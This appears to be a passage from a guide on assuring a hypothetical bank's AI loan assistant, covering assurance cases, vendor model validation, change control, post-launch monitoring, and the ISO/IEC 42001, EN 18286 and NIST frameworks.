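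The whole-airspace case contained a *fallacy of composition*, the inference that a system is safe because its parts are. Its argument covered each geographic area separately but left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in adjacent areas. A team of AI agents presents the same problem.

The sample was small, two of the three cases were preliminary, and a fault in the argument does not mean the system was unsafe. The disagreement between the reviewers is more useful. Some of it arose because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring fault, but the two also picked out entirely different passages as ambiguous in the first case, so one competent reader will probably miss a lot.

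The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of how many faults both missed. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer B found four of reviewer A's ten faults, or 40%. If B's eight faults were also 40% of all the faults present, there would be about 20, six more than the two reviewers found together. This assumes the reviewers worked independently and every fault was equally easy to spot, so the real number could be quite different. Still, a bank whose two reviewers find almost no faults in common should ask a third person to look.

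### Why one confidence score is risky

Committees like a single number, and several researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence to place in an argument. These calculations combine people's judgements about every claim and piece of evidence, unlike the upper bound on an error rate, which is calculated from a defined sample.

Averaging confidence across claims is the simplest method, but it can overstate confidence in the top claim. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in four of the loan assistant's five claims but only 5% confident in the claim about disparities between ethnic groups. The average is 77%, but confidence in the top claim cannot exceed 5% because the assistant is fit only if all five claims are true. Even if reviewers were 95% confident in every claim, and their doubts were independent, their confidence in all five together would be only about 77%.

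More elaborate methods can fail in similar ways. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines 12 proposals and shows by example that nine of them can give implausible results. The other three had no suitable worked example to build on.

One method scores separately how far the evidence is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. When they changed the evidence on one hazard from strong to very poor, the sufficiency score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.08. An author could therefore improve the score by splitting well-controlled hazards into smaller ones.

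In another method, confidence that the system was safe was about 90% when analysts almost fully trusted the list of hazards, and fell only to 86% when they almost entirely distrusted it. Such high confidence is hard to justify when analysts have so little trust in the hazard list.

Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that these examples do not prove that the methods are wrong on average. Supporters would need experiments showing that different analysts reach similar scores and that higher scores go with fewer accidents. The evidence they had offered was thin, chiefly an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 experts. Until better evidence exists, a bank can use a score to start a discussion, but should not set a pass mark such as "85% confidence" for approval.

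### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who proposed *Assurance 2.0*, accept much of this criticism. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports their view that no single measurement can capture confidence. They propose a demanding standard, *indefeasibility*, which requires the people making the case to search for doubts, or defeaters, so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. This search includes attempts to argue the opposite case, and is also meant to counter confirmation bias.

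They also want most steps to be *deductive*, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true. The largest gap in the tender case is a step that isn't deductive, because a process can be as consistent as its predecessor and still be less fair or less secure. The case would need additional claims about fairness and security, with evidence for each, or a top claim limited to consistency.

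Once someone raises a defeater, the authors have three options. Suppose someone doubts the loan assistant's safety case because the omissions planted in the officers' trial were too easy to spot. The bank could answer the doubt by showing that the planted omissions matched the assistant's own. It could reduce the doubt by adding software that highlights, on the officer's screen, any debt missing from the summary. Or it could record a *residual doubt*, which the committee must knowingly accept.

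The last option is open to abuse because someone has to decide which doubts are small enough to accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of a claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day, where there is a known doubt about how quickly the monitoring works. The paper assumes for this example that the remaining doubt is minor, and its method then lets practitioners ignore it when they weigh the evidence. The method leaves them to set the thresholds for such decisions. A project team under pressure to launch could call every doubt minor, so the bank should give that decision to its model risk team.

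Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic" and expect that in many situations people will judge whether the remaining doubts are significant. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies doubts drawn from published cases. The classification could prompt reviewers to consider more doubts, but the paper leaves tests with users to future work. The approach is sensible, though its supporters have yet to show that it finds more faults than an ordinary careful reading.

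Another defence of assurance cases is that they at least let others examine and criticise the reasoning. In the tender case, for example, an outsider can find the undefined unit and the double use of Δ because the paper states its claim, limit, sample and method. A one-line statement that the tool had passed its tests would have hidden both faults.

But this advantage depends on someone reading the case closely. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control case that could exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may check only its presentation. The review process the paper describes, also from Kelly, has four stages: understand the argument, check that its structure follows the rules, check that it states enough to be judged, and try to defeat it. A reviewer who runs out of time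 after the second stage has found only formatting errors.

### Can language models review a case?

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of this work. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four assurance cases on each of the four stages above, five times with each of three styles of instruction, making 960 reviews.

Some reviews were useful. In the case for a pump that delivers painkillers, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" as unsupported and suggested test results that could support it. Other reviews referred to parts of the argument that did not exist, or missed duplicate labels although the researchers had told the model to list them all.

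The models also disagreed about how good the cases were. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. These scores may be low partly because the measure tends to be low when most ratings are close together, as they were here. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to refine the models' reviews.

The experiment gives little evidence of how many faults the models missed, because there was no agreed list of them. One of the researchers rated all the reviews for usefulness, coherence and detail. The four models are also much less capable than those available in late 2026, so a new test might give better results.

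*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) instead trains a smaller language model on expert judgements to grade the doubts that a larger model produces, which could spare reviewers from reading many poor ones. The paper describes its case study as a foundation for later experiments.

Organizations also have some reason to be cautious about automating the writing of assurance cases. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from people who do so despite struggling. If the effort of writing a case makes a bank's staff notice that they have no test for hidden instructions, they could miss that gap when a fluent draft is generated for them.

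A bank can test its reviewers, human or AI, much as it tests its credit officers. Someone outside the review team could copy an old case and plant ten known faults, such as a test report for the wrong model version or a conclusion broader than its evidence. The bank would learn more from the share of faults reviewers find than from their ratings of how good the case seems. It should also count false alarms, as in the officers' trial.

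### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer of the loan assistant's case could start with these questions, and should return the case to its authors if the first two have no clear answer.

- What exactly does the top claim cover? If it includes fairness or security, find the evidence for each.
- What does each percentage count, and out of how many? Recalculate at least the figures on which the approval depends.
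- Who set each limit, when, and why? Work out the worst result that would still have passed.
- Could every lower claim be true and the top claim false? If so, look for the missing claim.
- How did the test differ from everyday use? Compare the documents, the officers' workload and what they saw before deciding.
- What result would have counted against the claim, and did anyone try to produce it? Ask for failed runs as well as successful ones.
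- Which doubts did the authors accept as minor? Someone who does not need the launch to succeed should agree with them.
- Do the credit officers recognise the process that the case describes? Ask several of them to show how they handle a summary that omits a debt.

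## How can a firm validate a bought model that keeps changing?

The loan assistant's assurance case covers model version 4.1, but the vendor decides how long that version stays available. The bank cannot inspect the model's training data or code, yet it remains answerable for the results. The Federal Reserve takes the same position on the vendor models its guidance covers. The bank therefore needs the vendor's cooperation, its own tests of each version, and a way to detect unannounced changes.

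### What a bank can get from the vendor

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a *general-purpose model*, which can perform many kinds of tasks, to give documentation to firms that build systems on it. The duty began in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those firms to meet their own duties under the act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not require test results. Makers may protect trade secrets, and most free and open-source models are exempt.

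Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, promise to answer requests for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, and to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years. The bank could learn from these documents whether a 40-page bank statement fits into a single request, but not whether the model would summarise it correctly. A vendor's system card usually includes test results, but not for loan applications.

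Many vendors also supply a security attestation report, most commonly a SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A clean Type 2 report is good evidence that the vendor restricts access to applicants' payslips, but it provides no evidence about omitted debts. The bank should check that the report covers the service it is buying, since a new AI product may be outside the scope, and read the list of controls that customers must operate themselves.

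The contract can fill some of the remaining gaps.

| Contract term | What the bank gains | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Time to test a new version before it goes live | Whether the vendor gives notice of smaller changes, such as new filters |
| Version pinning (the right to keep using one named version) | Stable behaviour during testing and after launch | That the name always refers to the same model |
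| Audit access | A look at the vendor's records and procedures | How well the model handles the bank's applications |
| Notice of incidents | Early warning of faults that other customers have found | Anything the vendor has not noticed or does not count as an incident |

Small buyers often have to accept standard terms, but the Digital Operational Resilience Act gives financial firms in the EU some help. Since January 2025, it has required contracts for technology that supports a critical or important function to include rights of access, inspection and audit. It also requires an exit plan for such services. Consumer lending would probably count as an important function at this bank.

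A bank that wants full control over versions can instead run an *open-weight* model, whose developer lets anyone download the model file. The bank can then record the file's hash and keep the same model for as long as it likes. But it has to run and secure the model itself, may receive less documentation, and usually has to accept a less capable model.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example of a model performing worse at a customer's site than its vendor reported is one that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis.

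The researchers measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. These figures imply that the alerts caught about a third of the cases.

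Most of the gap came from different definitions. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted, because an alert at that point is of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. A bank could face the same problem if a vendor reported "98% accurate summaries" but counted only invented facts as errors, not omissions.

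A result from one hospital also may not hold at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, similar to or better than Epic's reported 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. A bought model can therefore perform as well as its vendor reports, at least after local adjustment. The study did not test the model without that adjustment. Alerts already in use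 may also have influenced which patients doctors treated for sepsis, and therefore which cases the researchers counted.

Local testing was still necessary. One health system needed an alert threshold score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and another needed 37. The first would have missed many more patients at the second's threshold. Even at the right thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases arose in that hour before a count was available, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude them from the AUC. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

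### How many hospitals test locally?

In a 2025 paper quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 79% used models from their records supplier, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The University of Minnesota adds that hospitals with less money, and those relying on outside developers, were less likely to test. These hospitals have the most to learn from testing because they know least about how their models work.

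In the 2024 survey, ONC found that 71% of hospitals with predictive models connected to their records had tested all or most of them for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. The share that had tested for bias rose from 44% to 57%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but included hospitals whose models were not connected to their records. In this wider group, 66% tested most or all models for accuracy, 53% tested them for bias and 53% monitored them after launch. A third did none of these for most of their models.

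These figures may be too high. Only about half of hospitals responded, and they reported their own practices, so a "test" could mean anything from a full validation to a quick look at a dashboard.

US hospitals have since adopted language models quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and that 85% of those had tools from third-party developers. The share with generative AI connected to patient records roughly doubled in a year, from 32% to 61%. The paper has no figures on local testing, so it is unclear whether testing kept up.

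### Why a new model reopens the approval

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Testers can measure this by taking the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly rather than declined.

In the loan assistant, a model's tendency to guess would matter when a payslip is unreadable. Suppose the model cannot read the income figure in 2,000 applications a year. A model that guessed in 5% of them would invent 100 incomes, and one that guessed in 60% would invent 1,200. A bank that changed models to get better summaries could therefore introduce a fault that its officers had rarely seen and its original tests barely covered. The bank should treat a model from a new vendor as a new system, and a new version from the same vendor as a change that needs evidence before launch.

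### Change control for the loan assistant

Suppose the vendor gives 90 days' notice that version 5.0 will replace version 4.1. The bank begins with a *frozen test set*, a fixed collection of past applications for which officers have already recorded the debts, income and other key facts. It can use the 3,000 applications from the original accuracy test. Software can check most of each new summary against the recorded facts, leaving officers to read the summaries it flags and a random sample of the rest. The people who write the prompt should not see these applications, because they could tune the prompt to them.

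The testers run both versions on the same 3,000 files, with the same prompt and settings. Suppose version 4.1 makes serious errors in 12 files and version 5.0 in 18. The new version passes the original test, because 18 errors in 3,000 files give an upper bound of about 0.9% on the serious error rate, below the 1% pass mark. It is harder to establish whether the new version is worse than the old one. If both versions fail on the same five files, seven errors are unique to the old version and 13 to the new one. Two equally reliable versions would produce a split at least this unfavourable to the new one about 13% of the time, so the evidence of a decline is weak.

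The testers will learn more from reading the 13 files. If nine of the files omit instalment purchases from online shops, the bank has found a specific fault that it can try to correct in the prompt.

Recommendations can also change while the error rate stays the same. Suppose the two versions give different recommendations on 150 files, but two runs of version 4.1 differ on 60. The new version then accounts for roughly 90 of the changes, or 3% of the files, which would affect about 3,000 applicants a year if the firm receives 100,000 applications. Officers should review a sample of these cases without knowing which version produced which recommendation, and the testers should repeat the matched test for ethnic disparities.

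A frozen test set gradually goes out of date. For example, applications from 2026 cannot include a type of loan the bank launched in 2027. Each time they test the model, the testers should add a few hundred recent applications and report the results for those separately.

The bank should decide in advance how much each kind of change requires, before anyone has a launch date to protect.

| Change | Minimum response |
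|---|---|
| Prompt, settings or document-reading software | Compare old and new on the frozen set; repeat the attack tests |
| New version of the same model | The same, plus recent applications and the disparity test; repeat the officers' trial if the errors are of a new kind |
| Different vendor, new type of loan, or new role for officers | Full revalidation and a new approval |
| Unexplained decline in live results | Restrict use and investigate; full revalidation if the cause remains unknown |

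If the bank allows each update to raise the rate of serious errors by 0.1 percentage points, five updates could raise it from 0.4% to 0.9% even if each one passed its check. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the last fully validated version as well as with the one it replaces.

The last step is *rollback*, a return to the previous version if the new one performs poorly. The bank could launch version 5.0 in two branches first and keep version 4.1 available for the others. This works only if the contract requires the vendor to keep the old version running for some time after releasing the new one. If the vendor withdraws the old version suddenly, perhaps because of a security flaw, officers will have to work without the assistant, so the bank needs enough officers who still know how. A rollback also doesn't reverse refusals the bank has already made. If the logs record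 the model version for each application, the bank can find those cases and review them.

### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law has the most developed legal form of this process. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

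After authorisation, the manufacturer checks whether each change is on the plan's list and was carried out exactly as the plan specifies, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If both are true, the manufacturer records the change in its quality system and needs no new submission. Otherwise, it must assess the change under the ordinary rules for device modifications. Healthcare Dive reports that the device must also stay within its intended use, and that the FDA has authorised such plans under all three of its main review routes.

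The bank's committee could approve a similar plan for the loan assistant. The list might include new versions of the same vendor's model. The methods would be the tests above with their pass marks, and the impact assessment would cover risks such as new kinds of omission. A version that met every condition could go live without another committee meeting, but one that failed even narrowly would go back to the committee, even if it was better in other ways.

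The comparison with medical devices has limits. A device manufacturer usually designs its own changes and can describe them in advance, whereas the bank knows only that its vendor will change something. The bank's plan would have to rely more on the tests, which may miss a fault that nobody thought to test for. The FDA also reviews a manufacturer's plan, while the bank would be approving its own. The model risk team should therefore set the pass marks, rather than the lending department, which wants the updates.

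EU law may allow the same approach. Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, but a change that the provider planned in the original assessment does not count as one. A bank acting as provider could therefore describe future vendor updates in its initial technical documentation, although it is unclear how specific the description has to be.

### Monitoring after launch

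Change control covers only the changes the bank knows about, so the bank also needs monitoring to detect the others, including new types of applicant, new habits among officers and unannounced changes by the vendor. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and divides monitoring into six categories.

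| Category | Possible indicator for the loan assistant |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Rate of serious errors in a weekly sample |
| Operations | Failed requests and delays |
| Human factors | How often officers open the documents and reject recommendations |
| Security | Hidden instructions found in uploaded files |
| Compliance | Refusals without specific reasons on file |
| Large-scale impacts | Approval rates by region and customer group |

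The report mainly records what practitioners find difficult and does not test any method. Participants described trouble setting baselines, detecting gradual decline and keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. Some said it was unclear what to do after monitoring found an anomaly. The correct answers needed to check outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. The field has also not settled how often to re-evaluate a system or what should trigger a re-evaluation, so the bank will have to choose its own triggers and be able to defend them.

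Suppose officers check 100 random summaries a week, which takes about 33 hours, and the bank investigates if they find three or more serious errors. If the true error rate stays at 0.4%, the bank will have a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the rate jumps to 2%, the check will take about three weeks on average to trigger an investigation, and the assistant will produce roughly 115 faulty summaries in that time. Detecting a rise to 0.8% would take about five months. The bank should therefore also look at totals over several months, and use software to check every summary for the debts listed in the credit bureau's data.

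To narrow down the cause of an alarm, the bank can send the same 50 old applications to the model every night and compare the results with earlier ones. If live errors rise but these results stay the same, the applicants or their documents have probably changed. If both change on the same day and the bank has altered nothing, the vendor has probably changed something. This check also partly addresses the doubt recorded under claim 5 of the assurance case, that the vendor could change the model without changing its name. It could still miss a change that affects only rare documents.

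Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements. One tool would build and update the case as test and monitoring results arrive, a second would let government bodies or accredited third parties check it, and a registry would store the approved versions. If the loan assistant made three serious errors in a week, the system could automatically mark claim 1 as challenged and alert the model risk team.

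Automatic updates suit some claims better than others. Software can refresh an error rate every week, but a person must judge whether the weekly sample still represents the bank's customers. The bank can measure Claim 2, on officers' checks, in live use only if it keeps planting errors in the summaries. It could plant a few each month and block each affected loan until the officer has seen the correct summary. Otherwise, the case would keep citing a trial from February while officers became used to a system that is nearly always right.

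## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework ask for, and what does citing them prove?

Retesting each new model version and checking 100 summaries a week protects applicants only if the bank keeps doing both for years. Two of the best-known standards for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, are meant to ensure that it does. A bank that cites either one is describing how it governs its AI, but a reader needs other evidence to learn whether the loan assistant works.

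### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for organisations that provide, develop or use AI. Its requirements for an AI management system are in clauses 4 to 10, under the same headings as ISO's other management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security:

- *Clause 4, context*: the bank identifies its legal duties and the people its AI affects, works out whether it is acting as a developer, provider or user, and sets the scope of the management system.
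- *Clause 5, leadership*: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- *Clause 6, planning*: the bank decides how it will assess and treat risks, how it will assess effects on individuals and society, and what objectives it is pursuing.
- *Clause 7, support*: it provides money, competent staff and control over documents.
- *Clause 8, operation*: it carries out the assessments and treatments it planned, and repeats the assessments at set intervals and after significant changes.
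- *Clause 9, performance evaluation*: it measures results, runs internal audits, and has top management review the findings.
- *Clause 10, improvement*: when something fails to meet a requirement, it corrects the problem, looks for the cause and checks that the correction worked.

Suppose the weekly sample contains three summaries that leave out a mortgage. The bank should have a record of that measurement under clause 9, and of the cause and correction under clause 10. If the correction is a new prompt, clause 8 may call for a fresh risk assessment. If one of these records is missing, an auditor can raise a *nonconformity*, a formal finding that the organisation has not met a requirement. The bank itself decides how many omitted mortgages are too many, because the standard sets no limit.

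### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Example for the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | An AI policy that fits with the lending policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | A way for officers to report omitted debts |
| Resources | 5 | A record of the model, data, software and staff the assistant needs |
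| Impact assessment | 4 | An assessment of what happens to applicants who wrongly receive a loan |
| System life cycle | 9 | Requirements, validation, release, monitoring and event logs |
| Data | 5 | The origin and quality of the test applications |
| Information for others | 4 | Instructions for officers, and a plan for telling people about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | A check that officers use the assistant only for consumer loans |
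| Suppliers and customers | 3 | A written split of responsibilities between the bank and the vendor |

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It first chooses the controls it needs to address its own risks, then checks Annex A for any it has forgotten. It can also add its own controls, such as the panel that shows officers every debt in the credit bureau's data. It then writes a *statement of applicability*, in which it lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it includes and leaves out.

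The bank's reasons for excluding controls deserve the closest reading. It might exclude all five data controls because the vendor trained the model. That is a fair reason for not documenting the training data, but the bank still chooses its own test data and sends applicants' documents to the model every day, so excluding all five would be a mistake. The certificate would not show whether the bank had made it, so a customer or auditor should also ask for the statement of applicability.

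Even a good statement covers the management system as a whole rather than each AI system. It might list event logging as in place because the bank's fraud models keep complete logs, even though the loan assistant's logs leave out the prompt version. A reader interested in the loan assistant has to ask how each important control works for that system.

### How certification works

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate. If it wants one, it hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025) describes the process from the point of view of an auditor at Schellman, which sells such audits.

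Stage 1 usually takes one or two days and covers the design of the management system, including its policies and documents. For the loan assistant, the auditor might read the procedure for testing a new model version. Stage 2 takes about one to three weeks, depending on the scope. Auditors interview staff, watch them work and collect evidence that they follow the procedures. An auditor might pick one prompt change from the release log and ask for the test results, or have a credit officer show how to reject a recommendation.

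Auditors would not normally repeat the tests. One auditor working full-time for three weeks has about 120 hours to audit the whole management system, but rechecking the summaries in the bank's accuracy test alone would take about 1,000 hours.

Once the organisation has dealt with any nonconformities, it receives a certificate valid for three years. Auditors return in the second and third years for shorter *surveillance* audits, which focus on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. Renewal requires another full audit.

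ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets additional rules for certifiers (ISO, 2025). A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". It can tell the bank that its change procedure has a weakness, but it cannot recommend a particular fix, because it might then return a year later and judge its own advice.

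The standard also requires audit teams to have technical knowledge of AI, sets rules for calculating audit time, and requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent arrangement. These rules reduce one conflict of interest, but another remains because the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

An accredited certificate comes from a certifier that an accreditation body has assessed. According to Sigman, that assessment includes watching the certifier carry out an audit, and the accreditation body repeats its review every year. An unaccredited certificate may look much the same. Sigman recalls that, before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was public, one organisation claimed to be the first with a certificate.

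Some of the demand for certification comes from commercial pressure. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires it from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, and that other firms want a standard way to answer their customers' questions about AI risk. A certificate can reasonably replace questions about whether a supplier has an AI policy or an incident procedure, but not questions about how often the supplier's model omits a debt.

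### How the loan assistant can fall outside the scope

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies only to the scope the organisation declared. Suppose the bank's certificate covers "the development and operation of fraud detection systems by the group analytics department". The bank could truthfully advertise that it is certified, but auditors would have had no reason to examine the loan assistant, which belongs to the consumer lending department and has nothing to do with fraud detection.

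A gap in a certificate's scope can be hard to see. A scope covering "AI systems developed by the bank" may or may not include a loan assistant that combines a bought model with the bank's own prompt and software. A certificate might also name the parent company when a subsidiary makes the loans. A customer's safest course is to ask the bank to confirm in writing that the scope includes the loan assistant, and to compare the answer with the bank's AI inventory.

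A system can be in scope and never be examined. Suppose the bank has 40 AI systems in scope and the auditors examine five in each of three annual audits. If they choose at random each time, the chance that they examine the loan assistant at least once is 1 − (35/40)³, or about 33%. Auditors who choose by risk would probably reach it sooner, but only if the bank has rated the assistant's risk correctly.

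The vendor may also hold a certificate. If its scope covers the service the bank buys, the certificate would be useful evidence that the vendor has a process for testing and announcing new versions. It would not be evidence about the bank's prompt or officers, because the vendor's auditors never saw them.

The management-system certificate could eventually help support claims about an AI product, process or service. ISO explains in ISO/IEC 42006 that a scheme for certifying these can use the certificate to avoid repeating checks. Such a scheme would still need its own requirements for the product, such as a maximum rate of serious errors.

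### Why Europe wrote its own standard

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, prefer to adopt international standards where they can. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission explains that they could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. They therefore wrote EN 18286.

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), defines *quality* as meeting legal requirements, although the published text may differ in detail. Elsewhere in quality management, the word includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a bank could please its customers with fast decisions and still fail on quality if its officers cannot properly oversee its AI loan assistant.

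Like the draft risk management standard prEN 18228, the draft treats *risk* as possible harm, including harm to fundamental rights, rather than as an effect on the organisation's own objectives. It also distinguishes the risk that the management system fails from the risk that the AI system harms someone. If the bank's only experienced validator resigned, the risk of the management system failing would rise immediately, even though the loan assistant had not changed.

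The draft also makes the scope easier to check, because a provider has to determine which AI systems its quality management system covers. A reader could look for the loan assistant by name. The provider remains responsible for work it outsources. The documentation must be suitable for auditors and common to all the systems covered, so it would accompany the loan assistant's technical file rather than replace it.

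A provider must then decide how to meet each of the act's main requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management and data to human oversight and accuracy. It can use a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) or another solution. If it uses another solution, the draft requires it to justify the choice and provide objective evidence that the system meets the legal requirement. For the loan assistant, stating in the technical file that "officers remain in control" would not be enough, and the trial with planted errors would be much better evidence.

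A bank with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could keep its training records, internal audits and document controls, then add the parts specific to EU law. The draft has an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and it adapts some of its text on leadership and objectives from that standard.

### What the October citation gives a provider

Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October, five days before the 19 October announcement mentioned earlier.

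A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to comply with the act, mainly with the quality management duties in Article 17. The provider does not need a certificate, but it must be able to show that it follows the standard. The presumption covers only the subjects in the standard, so an authority could accept the bank's quality management system and still find that the loan assistant breaches the accuracy requirements in Article 15.

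Banks fulfil most of Article 17 through EU financial law, so the new standard, EN 18286, helps them mainly with the few parts that remain. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promotes it with the phrase "This standard changes everything", which is an exaggeration for a bank. A software company that isn't subject to such rules gains more. Neither has to meet the Article 17 duties for credit systems until December 2027, but starting early would leave time to fix problems.

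The presumption also gives legal effect to documents that private organisations draft. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It said the Commission had not done enough to make the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive and accountable.

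The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the inquiry found no maladministration. In her decision of 25 November, Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, accepted that the Commission had taken steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more civil society groups. She also encouraged the Commission to press the bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions.

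The European Ombudsman's decision is milder than a finding against the Commission, though the title of its news item two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), could suggest one. The decision does not affect the status of EN 18286. More openness would still help people such as loan applicants, who seldom take part in writing standards but bear the consequences if a standard lets providers accept too much risk.

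### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as voluntary, and a companion Playbook suggests ways to carry it out. The framework has four functions, which NIST divides into 72 outcomes:

- *Govern* covers policies, accountability, staff and suppliers, and supports the other three functions. For the loan assistant, it includes naming the person who can switch the system off.
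- *Map* establishes the setting in which the organisation will use the system. The bank describes the purpose, the officers who use the assistant, the applicants it could harm and the parts it buys from the vendor.
- *Measure* covers choosing metrics, testing the system and tracking risks over time.
- *Manage* covers deciding which risks to treat, whether to deploy, and how to respond when something goes wrong.

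An organisation repeats these four steps as needed. For example, if measurements show that the assistant often omits debts owed to online shops, the bank may need to return to Map and identify which applicants have such debts.

A single outcome can involve a lot of work. Under Measure 2.5, for example, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system it intends to deploy is valid and reliable, and document the limits on applying the results outside the conditions in which the technology was developed.

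For validity, the bank can cite its accuracy test, which met the 1% limit on serious errors.

Reliability needs separate evidence, because a system can have a low average error rate and still give inconsistent recommendations. In the bank's comparison of model versions, two runs of version 4.1 gave different recommendations on 60 of the 3,000 files, or 2%. At that rate, in a year with 100,000 applications, about 2,000 people would get a recommendation that depended partly on which run the officer saw. The bank could run every application twice and refer the ones with conflicting answers for fuller review. It has to decide whether the extra consistency is worth roughly doubling the cost of using the model and creating more work for officers.

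For the limits, the bank can reuse its model card's entry on debts that appear only in bank statements and add that all the test applications came from 2026.

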